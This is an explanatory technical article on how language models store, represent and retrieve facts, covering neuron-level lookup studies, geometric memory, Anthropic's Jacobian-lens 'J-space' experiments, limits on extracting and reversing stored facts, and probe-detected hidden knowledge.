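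### Google DeepMind's search for the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues tried to explain that missing step neuron by neuron but mostly failed, even though they knew which layers carried it out and the task was about as simple as factual recall gets.

Retrieving a fact about a person is difficult partly because a name combines a first name and a surname. Suppose a neuron adds a score for each and fires when the total passes a threshold. If it fires on two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, their four scores add up to more than twice the threshold. Swapping the surnames leaves that sum unchanged, so the neuron must also fire on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A neuron of this kind therefore cannot detect every basketball player and nobody else.

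Nanda and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation of how a model retrieves facts about an athlete. In that explanation, each athlete has a neuron that fires only when both parts of the name are present, then outputs every fact the model stores about that person. They found mixed evidence for their next hypothesis, "hash and lookup", in which the first few MLPs scramble the name so that every full name gets its own vector, almost unrelated to the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan". Later neurons could then use the sum of all basketball players' scrambled vectors as a key. The strongest form of this hypothesis is false, and a weaker form explains only part of what happens.

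When the researchers patched the connections between the five MLPs, recall broke down, so each layer depended on what the earlier ones had written rather than simply repeating their work.

They came to suspect that there was little more to find. If a mapping is arbitrary, the task doesn't require the intermediate steps to mean anything. The individual neurons in Nichani and colleagues' construction don't, for example. They also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, and these were no easier to interpret. They advised studying how models represent facts after the look-up and treating the look-up itself as a table. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" and counted them as a reason to give up on fully reverse-engineering models.

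The chosen facts may also have made the search harder. Recording which of three sports an athlete plays takes at most 1.6 bits, so the sports of all 1,500 athletes take fewer than 2,400 bits. At two bits per parameter, they would fit into about 1,200 of the model's 2.8 billion parameters. The weights that matter for these facts are also needed for a huge number of others.

#### Many neurons with related meanings

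Shone and Dunlap found in their November 2026 work for Anthropic's fellowship programme that the many neurons behind a fact mostly represented related concepts. On this account, recalling Michael Jordan's sport might draw on separate neurons for basketball, Chicago and famous athletes, each adding some support for the right answer.

The finding is evidence against the idea that facts are spread over neurons at random. It may also help explain why editing a fact is difficult. A neuron for Chicago presumably helps with many facts, so changing it to edit a fact about one athlete would affect the others. The finding also fits broader evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers thought in 2023.

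It doesn't overturn the Google DeepMind result, though, because the two projects addressed different questions. Shone and Dunlap interpreted each neuron's output using the words that its output vector favours. Nanda and colleagues studied how early neurons recognise a name and select the right attributes for it. The neurons' outputs for Michael Jordan could make sense even if the rule that connects his name to those neurons is an arbitrary table.

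Interpreting neurons through words also works best in layers where the model has probably already retrieved the fact. Avrahamy and colleagues report that their method, which relies on the same connection to the vocabulary, makes its strongest gains in middle and late layers, but in Pythia the sport was readable by layer 6 of 32. Applying the 2026 tools to the early layers on the same 1,500 athletes would be a fairer test of whether the look-up remains partly unexplained because of the model itself or because of the tools used to study it.

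In a comment on the project, LawrenceC suggests that researchers may not need a complete account of the look-up. They could understand the circuits that use a fact without being able to explain how the model produces it.

### Facts as positions

In an associative memory, the keys can be random because the matrix holds all the associations. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) propose that networks often store facts in another way, by arranging the token vectors so that related things lie close together. They call this geometric memory. These vectors are part of the weights, so this storage is also permanent.

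The two kinds of memory score a pair of items $x$ and $y$ differently:

$$\text{associative: } e_y^{\top} W e_x , \qquad \text{geometric: } e_y \cdot e_x .$$

Suppose a training text contains four facts: Ana has worked with Ben, Ben with Carla, Dan with Eve, and Eve with Fay. An associative memory with perpendicular keys gives each of these pairs a score of 1 and every other pair 0. A geometric memory could instead give each person two coordinates, one for each connected group, with Ana and Carla at (0.59, 0), Ben at (0.84, 0), Dan and Fay at (0, 0.59), and Eve at (0, 0.84).

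| Pair | In the training text? | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ana and Carla | No | 0 | 0.35 |
| Ana and Fay | No | 0 | 0 |

The text never mentions Ana and Carla together, but the geometric scores show that they are connected and that Ana and Fay are not. The positions come from the leading eigenvectors of the table of who worked with whom. Those eigenvectors capture the broad pattern of connections, including indirect ones, but lose some detail, which makes the scores less precise. Ana and Carla score 0.35, not far below the 0.50 of a real fact, so a model could easily report that the two had worked together.

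Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether trained networks do this, using a graph with one central node and many separate paths of equal length leading outward. They trained transformers from scratch to name the neighbours of every node, in both directions, which stored the whole graph in their weights. They also gave the models complete paths from the centre to some of the endpoints, then asked for the paths to held-out endpoints.

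The first step of such a path is the hardest, because the model has to choose the one branch that leads from the centre to the requested endpoint, and the first node on that branch never appears next to the endpoint. With an associative memory, the model would have to work back from the endpoint one edge at a time before choosing the first node. Training does not reward completing part of that chain, so learning it should take a time that grows exponentially with the length of the path. In a geometric memory, all the nodes on one path lie near each other, so the model only has to pick whichever first node is closest to the endpoint.

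The models succeeded even on very large graphs, and so did Mamba, an architecture without attention. In earlier work, models failed at the same kind of task on small graphs when the graph was in the prompt. A relation that is hard to work out from the activations can therefore be easy to read once training has built it into the weights.

The cause of the geometry is unclear, as the paper's title states. A shortage of space can't explain it, because it also appears when a look-up table would take no more room. Practice at finding paths can't explain it either, because it appears even when the models train only on neighbouring pairs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied Node2Vec, a much simpler model that learns one vector per node and has no layers in between. They trace the geometry there to a tendency of ordinary training to favour the leading eigenvectors, but they haven't shown that it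 arises in transformers for the same reason. The transformers' vectors were also less neatly arranged than Node2Vec's, which suggests a mixture of both kinds of memory.

Researchers don't yet know how much of a language model's knowledge takes this form. The evidence comes from artificial graphs in which every node is a single token. Attempts to get language models to combine stored facts without written reasoning have had mixed results. Geometry should help most with densely connected knowledge, such as places or family trees. It can't help much with a fact like the founding year of an obscure museum, which doesn't follow from the museum's connections to anything else.

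The two kinds of memory would also respond differently to editing. In an associative memory with nearly perpendicular keys, an edit to one fact barely affects the others, but in a geometric memory, moving Ana away from Ben also moves her away from Carla and everyone else in the group. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that these dependencies between facts could limit how precisely a model's knowledge can be edited or removed.

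## How one representation serves many operations

The attributes that a model retrieves for "Michael Jordan" are useful only if later layers can read them from the activation vector. The model may use Jordan's sport to answer a question about which sport he played or about the shape of the ball. If each kind of question required its own copy of "basketball", the vector would fill up quickly. A single copy would be enough if every later computation could read the same direction.

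In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee's team at Anthropic looked for such shared directions in Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The France and China experiment mentioned at the start comes from this paper.

### The Jacobian lens

The team began with the words that a model could say. Adding a small vector to the residual stream at one layer and position changes what passes through the remaining layers, which shifts the final vectors at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the shift, so a matrix can describe the relation. This matrix, the Jacobian, gives the change in each coordinate of a final vector per unit change in each coordinate of the earlier residual stream vector.

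The Jacobian for a single prompt depends on what that prompt requires. In a question about capitals, strengthening "France" would also make "Paris" more likely, while in a recipe it might favour "butter". The team therefore averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of positions in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right] .$$

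Effects that occur in only a few contexts have little weight in this average. What remains is a vector's general tendency to make the model say a particular word, now or later. If $g_w$ is the scoring vector for the word $w$, then the word's direction at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_w = J_\ell^{\top} g_w ,$$

because $g_w \cdot (J_\ell h) = v_w \cdot h$. Ranking the whole vocabulary by these inner products gives a list of the words that an activation vector favours. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens.

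An older method, the logit lens, scores a middle-layer vector with $g_w$ directly, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. It works nearly as well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens fits a map that predicts the model's final output, so it tends to give the answer early. On a question where reaching the answer "red" requires identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

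The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it only shows the next token. The team's findings concern the layers in between.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has coordinates, so some combination of the word directions can reproduce almost any activation vector. The team therefore allows only small combinations. The J-space is the set of all vectors of the form

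$$\sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w , \qquad c_w \ge 0 ,$$

where $S$ contains at most $k$ words, usually no more than 25. With three directions in a plane and $k = 1$, the J-space would be three rays from the origin, and most of the plane would lie outside it.

Any activation vector then splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The team approximates the nearest point using an algorithm related to matching pursuit.

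### One edit, sixteen questions

A swap exchanges the amounts of two words in a vector. Let the directions for France and China be (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the activation vector be (2.3, 0.4, 3). This vector is 2 times France, plus 0.5 times China, plus (0, 0, 3). Exchanging the amounts gives

$$0.5\,(1, 0, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (1.7,\ 1.6,\ 3) .$$

The part that belongs to neither word stays the same. A double-strength swap applies the change twice, leaving −1 times France and 3.5 times China.

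The researchers wrote prompts for 16 functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four possible arguments, so each function had 12 ordered pairs to swap, for 192 trials in all. They made each swap at every position through a band of middle layers, and used the same swap regardless of which function the prompt used.

When the edit replaced France with China, the answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to match. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency became the yuan. It argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

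Replacing the word "France" in the prompt would also change all four answers. The swap is more informative because it changes the vector along only two directions, which the team had found without using any questions about countries.

The swap worked in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, some with months, few with animals, and none with number words. In most of the failures, the model still gave the right answer for the original word, but the answer for the new word had often moved up the ranking.

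Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present, which makes sense because exchanging two small amounts hardly changes the vector. Number words were the most weakly present. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens found the wrong directions for them.

### Swapping a step that appears nowhere in the text

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

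The team repeated this with 50 two-step questions. The answer changed to match the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Models often fail at questions like these even when they have stored both facts, but Sonnet 4.5 got nearly all of these right without the edit.

The team also swapped the answers' own directions and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network. If the direction for "spider" simply overlapped with the one for "8", so that the swap inserted some "6" directly, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

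An arithmetic example is harder to explain away. Given "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42 before reaching 49.

| Swap | Resulting answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The first two swaps insert the same number but produce different answers, depending on which step the number replaces. This couldn't happen if the direction for 63 carried a fixed answer.

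Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Both explanations for the number words remain possible. The lens can find number directions that the model uses, but some arithmetic on small numbers seems to bypass them. This evidence comes from only one prompt, which contains digits instead of number words.

The shared format also extends across languages. When a prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the model's Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

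### How much of a concept lies in the J-space

To test whether the lens directions are just one of several equally good ways to reach a concept, the team built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the activation vector just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance (its squared length) lay in the J-space.

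The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before the answer, the lens might show "soccer". They tried to swap the chosen item for another, using either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the remainder. They ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, using vectors for the unspoken intermediate concept. About 10–15% of the variance of those vectors lay in the J-space.

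| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer first, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row helps explain the one above it. The remainder has some effect, but mostly because later layers use it to write the concept back into the J-space.

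In the first test, the team scaled all the edits to the same length. The J-space part of the original concept vector is only about a quarter as long as the rest, so the scaling made it several times stronger relative to the rest than it normally is. The 59% and 5% therefore overstate how much the J-space part contributes at its natural length.

### Information that serves only one purpose

If most of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space, the model presumably uses that part for something. The team found two cases in which the model uses information for a routine task without reading it from the J-space, even though other tasks depend on reading the same information there.

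The first experiment used passages in Spanish, each accompanied by a question. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's positions. When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected inserted French sentences. The results were similar across eight passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task.

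The edit left the passage unchanged, so the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the earlier Spanish words. But it could also have used those words to name the language, and on that task it followed the edit.

The second case was line length, which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks along a curve in about six dimensions, as an earlier section described. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Swapping every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the researchers asked for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed the answer from F to S, the first letter of "sixty".

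The swap didn't move the line breaks, but this is weak evidence because a swap can do little when neither number is in the J-space. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly without any numbers there. It had the count in a form that served one purpose, and wrote it in the shared format only when a question required it.

In an experiment that separated the two forms more directly, the team told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a probe for Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed, hardly changed. The probe did respond to real Python code. The instruction changed what the model had available to report but barely changed how it represented the code outside the J-space.

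### What the model loses without it

The team also removed J-space content in bulk. At each position in a band of layers, they set the vector's components along the ten most active word directions to zero. They kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself.

With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance was almost unaffected on multiple-choice exams, sentiment and grammar judgments, and finding an answer in a given passage. Summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets got much worse, falling well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. School mathematics problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps held some of the intermediate results.

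On factual questions, scores held up on MMLU, which is multiple choice, but dropped sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. So the J-space matters for some tasks that look like simple recall.

The researchers describe the division as one between flexible and automatic processing. They concede that they can't predict which kind a given task will use, and they suggest defining automatic tasks as those the model can still do after the J-space is removed. This makes it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space, so the useful finding is which tasks are automatic.

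### How much fits at once

To estimate the J-space's capacity, the team rebuilt activation vectors from word directions, adding more until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 directions. Together, those directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

Such a small share can still be readable. Suppose a vector of length 1 has 4,096 coordinates, and 25 nearly perpendicular directions share 10% of its squared length equally. Each has a strength of √0.004, or about 0.063. If the other 90% is unrelated to these directions, it adds noise of only about 0.015 to each read-out. If 100 directions shared the same 10%, each would have a strength of about 0.032, only about twice the noise. This example doesn't prove that noise sets the limit in Claude, whose width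 Anthropic hasn't published.

Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. After the model had read just "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With lists of 80 related words, nearly the whole list was present after the model had read the first few. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

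Tasks can also compete for space. While copying a sentence, the model could represent two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, at the same position. But when working out 3² − 2 replaced one of the concepts, the result and the remaining concept rarely appeared at the same position. The result reached the lens's top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the arithmetic was the only task besides copying.

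These figures don't determine $k$, the number of features active at once, because they cover only the directions tied to words. The remaining variance, more than 90% of the total, may contain many more active features.

### Why many layers can read it

Nanda gives a reason to expect a shared format in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic commissioned. If many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, one shared direction spares each pair from needing its own, like a standard interface in a computer program. A concept that passes between only two circuits doesn't need a shared direction. The shared direction could be arbitrary, but since one common use of a concept is to say its name, training may gradually align it with the direction that makes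 the model say the word.

The weights offer some support for this. The team fed single directions into the next MLP and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, word directions produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did, while the output vectors of individual neurons produced outputs no longer than random directions did. About 15% of neurons before the middle layers, and 60–65% within them, had input or output vectors that matched a word direction better than any vector from an equally large set of neuron weights. According to Anthropic, in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read from or write to these patterns as read from or write to ordinary ones.

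Some attention heads also seem to specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. The researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best. The model's top prediction on ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads. But when they planted a concept in the vectors and asked the model what it noticed, it named the concept in 9% of trials instead of 54%.

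### Does the method build in the result?

In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long object that the lens selects directions by their effect on later words, so their influence on later layers is unsurprising. They might influence the rest of the network in many unrelated ways and have little else in common.

They therefore separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider this well supported. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but want more evidence, partly because nobody has yet explained how content gets into the J-space. The strongest is that the stream also works like the workspace that some neuroscientists describe in the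 brain.

The objection is stronger against the measurements of the weights than against the swaps. A direction chosen because it makes the model say "China" could easily have made it answer "China" to every question, rather than "Beijing" to one and "Asia" to another.

### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens finds one direction per token, so it can't identify a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Photosynthesis" shows up only as the fragment "phot". This may explain some of the failed swaps.

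The team tried to get around the problem with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, another model writes passages for which $w$ would be the natural next word. The word's direction is then

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu) ,$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation vector at the end of those passages, $\mu$ is the average over all the words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in this way changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the two names didn't. The template lens works about equally well for short and long words, but like the tuned lens it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

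Neither lens shows how concepts fit together. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom, so it wouldn't show the role bindings described earlier even if the model used them.

### The comparison with the brain

The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised brain systems work separately, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, see close parallels between this workspace and the J-space, and call the finding a landmark.

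They also point out differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, while a transformer's layers run in one direction. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space shares its coordinates with everything else in the vector. The J-space's capacity of 25 also looks large next to the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory, though they suspect that counting tokens inflates the figure. The results on unrelated words support that suspicion.

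Another difference concerns "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache first objected that the Anthropic team hadn't shown it, so the team added an experiment in which they replaced a country's token vector with a blend of two countries' vectors. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network the activation vector was usually close to one country or the other. Part of this measurement didn't use the lens, so it gives independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the J-space begins. Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated, and doubt that the capacity limits are like those in humans.

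### A partial replication

Nanda and two colleagues applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and report in the same collection that the core claims replicated. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports, and tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or the limits of a weaker model.

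On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked to some extent, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If "Paris" is roughly a general French direction plus a direction for capital cities, the model can add the two to find the capital of the country that makes champagne, without first identifying France. Swapping France for another country would then change the answer partly because the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap.

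In Claude, the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap counts against this explanation. Even if the explanation is right about Qwen, it casts doubt only on the claim that the model reasons in two steps. A single French direction that combines with "capital" to give Paris and with "currency" to give the euro would still be one representation serving several operations.

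## Knowledge that is stored but cannot be used

A representation of "France" that many layers can read is useful only if the prompt makes the model retrieve it. Whether it does depends partly on how the training text presented facts about France. A network can recite a sentence perfectly and still fail to answer a simple question about it.

### Memorised but not extractable

Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated this in 2023 with invented biographies like those they later used to measure capacity. They wrote one six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 people. Every biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, in that order. After training a network on all the biographies, they fine-tuned it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

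The network had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger networks and many more repetitions didn't help, but varying the biographies did.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and orders | 96.6% |

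An associative memory would behave this way. When the network learns to predict Anya's employer from a single biography, her name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study always come before it. The key for retrieving the employer can depend on all of these, but a question supplies only the name. If the order of the facts keeps changing, the name is the only detail that always comes before the employer, so training favours a key that depends on the name alone.

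Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with probes on the last layer. In the network trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the network trained on varied biographies, the probe's accuracy was already close to 100% before the first attribute appeared. The exception was the birth date, which always came straight after the name. Even the network trained on single biographies answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

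A fact about a person can become extractable without more descriptions of that person. When Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of 100,000 other people, accuracy for people with one biography each rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The network had apparently learned to attach attributes to names in general. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Mixing questions into the original training also raised accuracy for people with single biographies, to 86.6%. Models trained on the web see many people described in many ways, so they can probably use more of the facts they store than the first experiment suggests.

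### Facts that a network can state but not compare

In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li used networks that could already state almost everyone's birth date and field of study. They fine-tuned these networks on questions that required one more step, such as whether a person's birth month was even, or which of two people's fields came higher in an arbitrary ranking of 100 fields. The table shows the results after training on questions about 50,000 people.

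| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Who has the later birth month? | 54% | 86% | 99% |
| Whose field ranks higher? | 50.5% | 54% | 99.6% |
| How far apart are the two fields? | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Even on the first question, the network reached only 76% accuracy after 10,000 training examples, although there are just 12 months to classify. Its accuracy at comparing fields was still close to chance after 2.5 million examples. Training on examples that wrote out the facts before the answer didn't help when the network later had to answer without writing them out.

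The network probably retrieves each attribute too late to use it. The probes found the attribute in the last layer, but if it becomes readable only there, no layers remain to compare it with anything. Once the network writes "Communications", the word is fed back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it. This would also explain why GPT-4 could tell, without writing the sum, whether two small numbers in a prompt added up to an even number, since those numbers were available from the start.

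GPT-4 often made mistakes when comparing birth dates it had stored. It was right 71% of the time for celebrities born between 1900 and 1950, and 52% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. However, these tests date from 2023, and most of the controlled experiments used networks with only 12 layers.

### When the second fact is in an earlier layer

Timing is a bigger problem when a question requires two look-ups. To name the birthplace of the composer of *Swan Lake*, a model must first retrieve "Tchaikovsky", then use that name to look up his birthplace.

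Pythia 2.8B turned an athlete's name into attributes mainly in MLPs 2 to 6. Suppose a similar model retrieves "Tchaikovsky" at layer 15. The neurons that could add his birthplace are in layers 2 to 6, which have already run. Attention can't send the name back to them, because information moves only to later layers within a pass. To retrieve the birthplace, the model must either have another copy of it stored after layer 15 or write "Tchaikovsky" and process the name from the first layer in a new pass.

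Storing a second copy of a fact takes up weights, so a model is unlikely to have one for every fact. This would explain why models sometimes fail at two-step questions even when they know both facts. But in Anthropic's J-space experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the two-step questions in one pass, so its later layers must have had the information required to answer them.

A model that runs the same layers more than once doesn't need a copy. In the looped models of Zhu and colleagues, the second pass could take "Tchaikovsky" to the neurons that store his birthplace. This fits their finding that looping greatly improved performance on tasks that combine facts but didn't increase capacity.

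They also trained two larger looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes through their layers, these models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. They also learn when to stop early, so easy tokens need fewer passes. The benchmark comparison is weaker evidence about storage than the controlled experiments because the ordinary models had different training data. Together, the results still suggest that combining facts depends on how many layers of computation a network can run, not just on how many weights it has.

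### "A is B" without "B is A"

Some facts are hard to retrieve even with unlimited layers, because the question supplies the wrong key. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given a description, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. After name-first training, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

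Models have no such trouble when the sentence is in the prompt. Both names are then in the activations, and attention can look up either one. The failure concerns the weights, and a one-way associative memory predicts it. Suppose that a matrix stores "Alice's husband is Bob" as

$$W = u_{\text{Bob}}\, e_{\text{Alice}}^{\top} .$$

Multiplying $W$ by Alice's key returns Bob, but multiplying it by Bob's key returns almost nothing because the two keys are nearly perpendicular. Answering "Who is Bob's wife?" requires a separate term, $u_{\text{Alice}}\, e_{\text{Bob}}^{\top}$, and adding it does not directly reduce the training loss on sentences that always put Alice first.

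Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in networks trained on biographies. Even when a question listed all of a person's attributes, the networks almost never produced the person's first name unless the training text had put some attributes before the name. These failures are also evidence against purely geometric storage, at least for isolated facts, because if a model stored the fact that Alice and Bob are a couple by placing them close together, either name should lead to the other.

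#### When the failure disappears

The most direct remedy is to train on text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained on each text backwards, keeping names intact. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The paper attributes the reversal failure to word order and rules out an inability to understand inverse relations.

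Hiding words during training and having the model fill them in can also teach it to recall facts in reverse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two versions of this method. Most training facts appeared in both orders, but the test facts appeared in only one. On facts about fictional celebrities, the two versions reached 86% and 45% accuracy on reversed questions, compared with almost zero for ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the first name in a sentence, because the model then got no practice predicting "Alice" from "Bob".

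A model that correctly answers questions about a fact and its reverse may still store the two separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the neuron activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe also couldn't tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to certain other facts. These results suggest two separate entries, although a nonlinear link could still connect them.

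Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a remedy that never shows the reversed fact. They added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". To see why this might work, let the columns of a matrix stand for Alice and Bob as inputs, and the rows for Alice and Bob as outputs. Leaving out the words "husband" and "wife", the matrices without and with the added sentences are

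$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

In both matrices, the lower-left 1 represents the forward fact and $x$ represents the reverse one. In the simplified transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, gradient descent favours matrices with a small nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be lower when the rows repeat one pattern. The first matrix has a norm of $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the reverse fact is missing. The second has a norm of 2.24 at $x = 0$ but only 2 at $x = 1$, so training fills in the reverse fact.

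The proof assumes that opposite relations, such as "husband" and "wife", have exactly opposite vectors. In a real model with a billion parameters, the added sentences raised success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce this failure, but the failure is not an absolute limit of models that read from left to right.

### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

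A model may also fail to produce an answer that it can pick out from a list. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this gap. For each question, they define knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}} .$$

They calculated $K$ from the model's outputs, using either the probability of generating each answer or the probability of replying "True" when asked to check it. They also calculated it from the activations, using a linear probe trained on other questions to recognise correct answers. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than every output-based method, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

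One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a generation probability of 0.76. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" check in five, and the probe in all eight.

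Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best output-based method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The reversal failure may explain part of this. The correct answers were authors, manufacturers, record labels and spouses. If most training sentences named an author before the book, the model would store the fact under the author's name. It wouldn't retrieve the fact from a question about the book, but could from a candidate answer containing the author's name. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the "True" check, which also includes the candidate, always outperformed generation probabilities.

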